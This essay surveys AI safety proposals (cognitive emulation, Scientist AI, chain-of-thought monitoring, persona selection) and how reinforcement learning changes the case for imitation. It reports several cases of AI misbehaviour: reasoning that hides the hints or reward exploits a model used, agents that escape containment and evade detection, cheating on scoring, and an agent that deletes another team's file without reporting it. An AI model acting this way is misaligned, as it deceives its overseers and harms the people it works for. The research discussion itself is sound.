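In February 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set out Conjecture's plan in *Cognitive Emulation*. The aim is a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Behavioral cloning, by contrast, rewards a network for matching a person's actions, however it arrives at them.

Leahy and Alfour used "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. The term covers most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. They expected any useful system to contain some Magic, but wanted its builders to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it was. They compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents unsafe uses of memory except in sections the programmer marks "unsafe".

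A bank that wants a program to decide on loans could train one network to read each application and answer yes or no. A cognitive emulation might instead use a language model only to copy the applicant's income and debts onto a form, then apply written rules as a loan officer would. Only the copying would then involve Magic, and a person can check the copied figures against the application.

The visible steps also have to include all of the system's reasoning. In Google DeepMind's loan experiment, a model wrote readable summaries but used their tone to pass on what it had inferred from the applicant's nationality. Conjecture would call this a leak, because the visible steps left out part of what the model was doing.

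Conjecture wanted people to be able to understand the finished system, so a whole brain emulation would not meet its standard. People might trust an emulation because they trust the copying process, but the copy would be as hard to understand as any brain. A step in Conjecture's system could run on a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it had the effects that human reasoning would have and no others.

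The main benefit would be a known limit on ability. People were still discovering what GPT-3 could do long after its release. Leahy and Alfour wanted builders to predict a system's abilities in advance and keep them within the human range, which existing laws and institutions assume. As a test, they suggested that replacing the people in a safety scheme with cognitive emulations should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. HCH, the tree of people who answer one another's questions, is one such scheme.

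They thought people know from long experience where human reasoning works tolerably well, not that it is safe in all conditions. A careless or malicious user could still do great harm with the system. They hoped careful users would apply it to research on aligning more powerful AI.

Leahy and Alfour also expected that builders could leave out most human emotions, values and desires, so that the system would work on whatever task it was given. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for machines that are safe for the same reasons people are. Most people don't commit atrocities partly because they don't want to. The safety of a cognitive emulation with no conscience would depend entirely on its limits and on people's ability to inspect it.

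### What critics found missing

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. In the LessWrong discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, readers complained that they couldn't evaluate the plan without those details, and one thought it sounded more like a wish than a research agenda. Another guessed that the work would consist of explaining parts of language models until less and less Magic remained. This reader had closely studied one such explanation, of how networks learn from examples in their prompt. It clearly matched only a linear model with a single layer, which is nothing like a language model.

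Several readers doubted that the approach could compete. This matters because a slower method can't prevent a disaster if someone using a faster one causes it first. One reader pointed out that researchers had tried something similar before deep learning and had made no progress until they switched to Magic. Conjecture had partly conceded the point by comparing its method to Deep Blue, a chess computer that required a lot of specialized human work and was far weaker than the later AlphaZero.

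Other readers questioned whether people are a good model for AI. One argued that human minds are hard to interpret, and that dividing an AI into components doesn't automatically make it understandable. A reader with a background in neuroscience replied that engineers could read and edit every connection in a cognitive emulation, restore it to an earlier state, and repeat a test thousands of times.

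The limit on such a machine's ability is also less certain than it seems, because nobody knows the upper limit of human thought. One reader noted that people were bad at arithmetic until somebody invented positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. A machine that reasons as people do might make comparable discoveries, especially if its owners ran many fast copies.

### What Conjecture built

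Conjecture later gave more detail on a web page, *Cognitive Emulation*, which has the same title as the original post. Developers would build AI component by component and use language models sparingly, each trained for a specific and predictable task. They would automate real office workflows first, then use what they had built to tackle harder ones. By the end of 2024, Leahy and Alfour (2024) were calling the project "cognitive software" in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*.

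Conjecture also offered Tactics, a tool for building AI applications. Its tutorials that December showed developers how to make a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

These products are much closer to ordinary software than to a human-level system with known limits. They show that programmers can build small applications in this style, but they don't show that the style works for tasks such as scientific research, where people can't write down most of the steps. Conjecture's closure isn't evidence against the idea either, since a company can close for many reasons.

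### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Mainstream developers arrived at readable reasoning another way, by finding that language models solve hard problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including Bengio, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argued that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to use this text as working memory, so a monitor that reads it may catch a plan to misbehave.

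They also warned that developers could easily lose this opportunity. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift from ordinary language. Training a model to write reasoning that looks good might teach it to hide its real reasons. Future designs might not reason in text at all. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release them.

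Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic had measured part of this a few months earlier, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In another experiment, models learned to exploit a flaw in their reward on more than 99 percent of problems, but in five of the six test environments they mentioned the flaw less than 2 percent of the time.

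These results show that a chain of thought can leave out the real reason for an answer. They provide little evidence about long plans that a model could not carry out without notes, because a model can use a hint without writing anything about it. The readable steps in a cognitive emulation would be the program itself, whereas a language model's written steps are more output and match its computation only as far as training happens to make them.

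### Imitation as a source of unwanted goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) treat imitation as one way AI could acquire dangerous goals. People have goals, deceive one another and try to stay alive, so an accurate imitator of people will sometimes do the same. Developers can't anticipate every prompt, so they can't be sure which kind of person a language model will imitate. Telling the model to be truthful doesn't fully solve this, because people given that instruction still sometimes lie or make mistakes.

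They also reject the human-level ceiling as a safeguard. A model can combine many people's knowledge, write its own software tools, and share information among its copies much faster than people can talk. In a model with these advantages, even an ordinary human wish to survive might be dangerous.

Michael Cohen helped develop this proposal. He and Hutter have also argued that imitation probably does not pose an existential threat. The two positions differ sharply in emphasis, but both can be true, since an imitator might lie to its operators, as people do, without trying to kill everyone.

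Recent events have made the concern about unwanted goals more concrete. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so these incidents don't show how much imitation contributed.

### A world model and an inference machine

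Bengio's group calls its alternative Scientist AI. In the 2025 design it has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. In simplified form, if $D$ is the data and $T$ a theory, the probability that $y$ is the answer to question $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T)$$

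Nobody can calculate this sum exactly for questions about the real world, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. The network would output the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model outputs the probability that somebody would write it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues revised the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). A Predictor now estimates the probabilities, and an Explainer suggests other relevant statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and uses the results to improve its answer. The user can also see these statements.

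The design depends on a step called contextualization, which rewrites the training data. If a seller claims online that a supplement cures colds, the rewritten data records only that the seller made this claim on a particular date. The design reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs, the results of running programs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

Suppose the system starts by giving the supplement a 10 percent chance of working, then reads ten sellers' websites that all say it works. Each seller would say so with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.8 if it didn't, independently of the others. The chance that it works rises to

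$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9^{10}}{0.1\times 0.9^{10}+0.9\times 0.8^{10}}\approx 0.27$$

If a trial then finds no benefit, and that result is nine times as likely if the supplement is useless as it is if the supplement works, the chance that it cures colds falls to about 4 percent. A language model trained on the same ten websites would learn to write that the supplement cures colds.

The Explainer has to evaluate whether each claim is true, so the Predictor is trained to judge truth even in fields where the data contains few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues assume that this training will generalize, because one fact can explain what many different people wrote, but they say that experiments still have to confirm it. They also specify what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished method. This is a large gap, because software that sorts the world's text into claims and established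 facts would need much of the judgment that the system is supposed to learn.

### Why a predictor might have no goals

According to the 2025 proposal, an agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by answering questions. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time.

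The case for expecting no goals relies mainly on how the system learns. For example, a system's forecast of whether a bank will fail could itself affect depositors. If the system publishes a figure of 5 percent, nobody panics and the risk is 5 percent. If it publishes 99 percent, depositors withdraw their money and the risk becomes 99 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has an average log-loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the first, because the outcome is more certain. Developers who kept whichever version predicted best after release would therefore favor the one that made the bank almost certain to fail.

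Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement called consequence invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers may not influence the current round of training, even through the choice of which saved version to keep. Those effects can enter a later system's data as ordinary observations. When more than one forecast would come true if published, a separate program chooses between them using rules that people have written and can inspect.

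That program also checks answers before releasing them. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if the two probabilities differ too much. Developers could use the same check to block actions proposed by other AI agents. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, expects this to be one of the system's uses.

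A user could still turn a harmless predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what somebody with a certain goal should do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result back. Training can't prevent this, so Bengio and colleagues have proposed guardrails, security measures and laws.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Consequence invariance removes an incentive, but an inner optimizer might appear anyway. The 2026 paper tries to limit the chance of this. It groups all possible Predictors by their training loss, and considers harms that need many coordinated errors, or very large ones, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a dangerous plan to be safe. If $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply such a fraction, then

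$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C\,R$$

For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

The result is only as reliable as the estimates of $C$ and $R$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because few patterns of error would serve a particular harmful plan, and that $C$ is modest because nothing in training rewards the harm, but they have not measured either for a real network. A skeptic could reply that highly accurate Predictors are also extremely rare before training, and that an inner optimizer might be among the easiest of them for training to find. Grouping Predictors by loss answers the first point, because it compares accurate Predictors only with one another. The second depends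 on how neural networks learn, which the theorem doesn't address.

They reply that the inner optimizer would have to reveal itself in the Explainer's statements or make a coordinated series of wrong predictions about harm. They admit that a network could also hold beliefs it can't put into words. Christiano was working on the same problem by 2021.

The theorem also measures harm using the ideal Bayesian answer, not the truth. If the data gives no warning of a hazard, the ideal Predictor won't detect it and the guarantee won't cover it. Christiano's argument about beings who manipulate a Bayesian predictor from inside one of its hypotheses also bears on this assumption, because it concerns the ideal answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or groups of interacting Predictors.

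### LawZero's first year and a half

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By September 2026, the governments of Canada and Germany had given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and test the main components of Scientist AI at scale.

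In the short term, the group plans to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail for other AI. This is practical, but the guardrail would start as an imitator of people, with the tendencies the project is meant to avoid. In the long term, the group plans to train a new system from scratch, and the stronger safety argument applies to this plan.

In experiments on today's language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, researchers at LawZero disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique developers have used during training that switches off parts of a network. A model that recognizes dropout might be able to work out that it is being trained, which it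 must know for deceptive alignment. The experiments support the worry behind Scientist AI, but don't test whether Scientist AI would avoid the problem.

### Two different uses of human thought

Conjecture and Bengio's group both wanted to keep human reasoning or knowledge while removing human motives:

| | Cognitive emulation | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes from people | The steps of their reasoning | Their writing, as evidence about the world |
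| What it leaves out | Most emotions, values and desires | Goals, and any action except answering |
| Intended ability | Within the human range | No human limit |
| Where safety should come from | Parts that people understand, with known limits | Training that ignores consequences, and a check on harmful answers |

This reverses the case for brain emulation, which relied on the copy keeping a particular person's conscience. Without a conscience, cognitive emulation becomes riskier once it is too capable for people to follow its reasoning. Scientist AI is supposed to become safer with more computing power, because its answers should approach the single correct probability for each question. If that held, it would be a great advantage, since developers are unlikely to stop at human ability.

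Cognitive emulation could prove too weak or too expensive to compete with ordinary AI, which would be easy to see. Scientist AI could fail without anyone noticing, if a network gave accurate answers and sensible explanations in every test but underestimated the danger of a few particular actions.

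## What reinforcement learning after pretraining does to the argument

Cognitive emulation and Scientist AI both depart from the way companies build their leading models. Those models first learn to imitate human text, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results whether or not a person would have produced them. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe no longer applies once this second stage begins, because it covers only systems that learn from imitation alone.

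### From copying text to earning reward

A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions if the text looks like an exam paper. To turn it into a dependable assistant, developers usually train it first on written examples of good answers, which is behavioral cloning on a smaller scale, and then use reinforcement learning. For qualities that people have to judge, such as helpfulness, the reward comes from a reward model trained on raters' preferences. For tasks with checkable answers, software can give the reward directly by comparing a number with the known solution, running a program against tests or verifying a mathematical proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced one of the strongest models of 2026, attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

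Cloning and reinforcement learning adjust a network in surprisingly similar ways. If $x$ is a task and $y$ a complete answer, the average change to the parameters $\theta$ points in the direction

$$\text{cloning: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_H}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

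The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change that makes answer $y$ more likely. Cloning applies this change to answers that people gave, $\pi_H$, while reinforcement learning applies it to the model's own answers, in proportion to their reward $R$. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, reinforcement learning amounts to cloning the model's own right answers.

### Why reward has no human-level ceiling

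Suppose people get a certain question right 20 percent of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake. Here is how the two training methods would score two models:

| Model | Right answer | Common mistake | Log-loss on people's answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people exactly | 20% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Nearly always right | 99% | 1% | 3.69 | 0.99 |

Behavior cloning minimizes log-loss, which is lowest when the model exactly copies the people it learns from. An imitator can still outdo those people by combining their knowledge or averaging out their mistakes, but its training doesn't push it to. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so it favors a model that is nearly always right over an exact copy. It keeps pushing the model to improve until it succeeds every time, and developers can then supply harder tasks.

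How far this goes depends partly on where the reward comes from. Human ratings stop being informative once raters can't tell a better answer from a more convincing one. A proof checker doesn't have this limit, so it can correctly reward work that people can't yet follow. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and related fields, some with proofs that the proof checker Lean had verified. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

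Imitation still determines where reinforcement learning starts, because training can only strengthen answers that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts will yield about ten successes. If it solves the problem once in a trillion attempts, ten thousand will almost certainly yield none, and the model will learn nothing. The first successes therefore tend to be things a person might have written. But each round of training changes what the model is likely to try next, so after many rounds it may succeed in ways that were extremely unlikely at the start. Developers can limit this drift with KL penalties and methods such as MONA, and they choose how strict the limits are.

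### The assistant as a character

Researchers at Anthropic think that imitation still explains much of how the finished models behave. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing. The idea extends *Simulators* beyond base models, and if it is right, reinforcement learning mostly changes which character the model imitates.

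Some of the evidence comes from odd behavior. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie." A developer has little reason to train a program to say that it wears clothes, but a human character might naturally mention them. Claude's warmth is weaker evidence, because Anthropic trains it to be warm. Anthropic also cites studies of models' internal workings, which suggest that models represent their own behavior in human-like terms.

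A more surprising result is that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to express a desire for world domination and an impulse towards sabotage, according to the summary in persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*. Cheating at code and ruling the world require very different skills, but a malicious character might try to do both.

An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose 5 percent of the characters a network can simulate are malicious. A malicious character cheats on half of its coding tasks, and any other character cheats on 5 percent. If training rewards three acts of cheating, and each counts as evidence about who the Assistant is, the probability that the Assistant is malicious becomes

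$$\frac{0.05\times 0.5^3}{0.05\times 0.5^3 + 0.95\times 0.05^3} \approx 0.98$$

If the instructions had asked for cheating, any cooperative character would have cheated too, and the probability would have stayed near 5 percent. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, but the comparison is reasonable because Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed that tuning with a KL penalty amounts to treating reward as evidence.

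The persona selection model preserves part of the original case for imitation. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI systems in terms of human psychology and adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data. But Christiano's copycat was supposed to be as trustworthy as its user, whom people already knew. The Assistant's trustworthiness depends on which character training selects, and rewarding cheating helps select a bad one.

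The evidence also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could give a network habits of pursuing reward that belong to no character in its training text, even if the network speaks and explains itself like a person. Heavier reinforcement learning would presumably make this more likely, so results from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### What a network with frozen weights can imitate

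Steven Byrnes, who had argued that approval-direction was worth keeping, expects imitation to matter much less in the long run. He thinks, though not very confidently, that present language models get most of their ability from imitating people. In 2025 he argued that more powerful AI would have to learn for itself, as people did when they developed mathematics with no software to check their proofs. His March 2026 essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* concerns only what a network can learn by imitating.

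By continual learning, Byrnes means more than remembering new facts. One of his examples is the deep Q-network of 2013, a program that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. It starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and changes them as it plays. Suppose a second network watches this program improve at the game Breakout over a million steps and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the second network's weights, as they do when they release a language model, and ask it to play. In simplified form, with $x_t$ for what happens at step $t$, $s_t$ for the situation and $a_t$ for the action:

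$$\text{learner: } w_{t+1} = w_t + \Delta(w_t, x_t), \quad a_t = \pi_{w_t}(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{imitator: } a_t = f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The learner's weights $w$ change at every step, while the imitator's weights $\theta$ stay fixed. To keep imitating the learner, the imitator has to compute from the record of play what all those updates would have done to $w$, using only its activations.

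An ideal predictor that considered every possible program could do this by finding the learner's own program and running it. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers. One reader of the essay estimated that a transformer can reproduce at most about one update per layer, so one with 100 layers might manage roughly 100 successive updates out of a million. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few updates.

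He concludes that a language model might imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but that it couldn't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years creating a new field.

Byrnes suggests a test in which researchers stop the recordings before the learner reaches its best play, then see whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything in them. A reader thought one paper had already shown this, because its imitator improved much faster than the program it had copied. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the published graph showed, and the reader agreed. He compared it to watching a friend take an hour to discover a video-game boss's weak point, then beating the boss in two attempts. The watcher still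 hasn't learned how to work out the next boss's weak point.

Another reader objected that the limit comes from transformers rather than from imitation, because a network that carried the right kind of internal state from one step to the next could in principle imitate a long course of learning. This seems right, and Byrnes says that an ideal imitator would succeed. His claim is best read as being about the networks developers can train in practice.

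If Byrnes is right, developers who want an artificial scientist will have to add some other kind of learning, and the reasons for thinking imitation is safe don't apply to it.

### Learning linear algebra from a textbook

Language models do have a kind of memory that needs no change to their weights. They can process a long document or write notes, then use that text in later steps. Byrnes devised a thought experiment to show why he thinks this isn't enough:

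1. Developers train a language model on data from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it.
2. They freeze its weights and put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its prompt.
3. They ask difficult questions that the textbooks don't answer directly, and see whether the model can develop the subject further.

Byrnes predicts that it would fail. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, so someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. A student can come to understand it by working through the book over weeks, because her brain changes as she learns. The model's weights don't change between passes, so it has to get from unfamiliar words to a useful next token within a single pass through its layers.

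A reader replied that the model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so with $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, it can perform roughly $L\times T$ steps in sequence. It could write a clear explanation of a matrix, suited to the way it processes text, and build on it later. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing notes that prove useful, and for looking elsewhere when a note doesn't help.

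Byrnes answered that notes only make the textbook longer, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model in a single pass, a textbook with notes added couldn't either. The reader thought that such a text might well exist for some model in the near future, but became a little less confident. Another participant pointed out that the channel is narrow, because the result of each pass has to fit into one token from a fixed vocabulary before the early layers can use it.

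Nobody has run the experiment, so people still disagree about how much a network can recover from its own writing. Newer results offer a little evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This suggests that a model can learn how a small new world works about as efficiently as a person can. The result doesn't refute Byrnes, because such a world contains far less to learn than linear algebra does, but it suggests that notes and temporary activity may be more powerful than he describes.

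The answer may also matter less than it seems. The same reader argued that AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since people have already developed the mathematics and engineering it needs. Another reader noted that ten years earlier, the argument might have seemed to rule out AI doing work that takes a human programmer eight hours, because the programmer has to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes didn't think this counted as learning, and said that somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do the work by recombining what they already knew.

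### Whether models invent new concepts

In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes made a looser remark about existing models. He said they were very good at using concepts from their pretraining data but bad at inventing or using new ones, and that mathematicians seemed to agree that models hadn't produced useful new ways of thinking. The remark doesn't follow from his argument about imitation, because these models had also been through reinforcement learning, and a system might invent a concept while solving one problem even if it couldn't keep learning for years. His strict claim could still be true even if this remark is wrong.

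The best evidence against the remark is the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which was among the results OpenAI released in October 2026. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method gives is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is likely to exist. Aaronson published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had tried to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of writing information redundantly so that a verifier can test it by reading only a few places. Researchers already had a "long code" and a "short code", and Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither, but "some alien craziness".

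A new mathematical object that settles a famous problem is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are bad at inventing concepts. But Moshkovitz was writing on the night of the release, about a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help, and she thought there might still be a proof based on a more natural code. Experts will also need time to learn whether the new code helps with other problems, as a new way of thinking should. People were making progress too. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone when they heard rumors of the AI proof.

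Byrnes could answer that the code recombines existing ideas. He says nobody needs to learn anything to imagine a pink fuzzy microphone falling out of a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies. But human inventions also recombine existing ideas, and without a rule for telling an invention from a recombination, no result could count against his view. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, joked that AI, unlike most mathematicians, was "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts that a month later Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in a proof of 17.4 million lines of Lean.

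The strangeness of the code matters as much to the safety argument as its novelty, because the copycat's main attraction was that it would never do anything its user wouldn't do. An expert who had spent years on the problem didn't recognize the model's approach as something a colleague might have tried. This is harmless in mathematics, where Lean can check the result however unusual the method, but developers have no comparable checker for actions in the world.

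### Above and below human level at once

On ordinary office and research work, the same generation of models still falls short of people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, on tasks from the research group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In an earlier round in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, averaging 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

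These results support a milder version of Byrnes's remark. A model can invent a strange code and still fall back on familiar ideas when asked to plan a study. The difference may come from what developers can reward. Hong and colleagues observe that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models towards those benchmarks. A program can check whether a proof is right but not whether a research plan is original, so training a model to plan research has to rely more on human examples and ratings. If this explanation is correct, models exceed people most clearly on tasks where reward has replaced imitation.

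The gap is also closing quickly in some areas. In Epoch's first attempt of this kind, by its researcher Anson Ho, AI failed every task. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

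Rewarding results can also change how models behave when a task offers a shortcut. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

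| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All of these models began by predicting human text, so pretraining alone is unlikely to explain why the worst cheats nearly eighty times as often as the best. Rates among Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. What developers do after pretraining probably accounts for much of the variation, and the low figures show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats often. The test covers only AI models, so it can't show whether a human worker would cheat more or less than 0.8 percent of the time.

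A low rate of cheating in tests doesn't rule out serious incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concluded that some of its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their actions had real effects. People sometimes behave this way too. Under the persona selection model, the explanation would be that training had made the Assistant a reckless character. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning had only taught the models that finishing the task is rewarded.

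These explanations call for different remedies, either improving the Assistant's character or correcting the rewards. Some evidence suggests that the explanations are connected. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in worse ways. The persona selection model would predict this, but the misbehavior began with a reward that the models could get by cheating.
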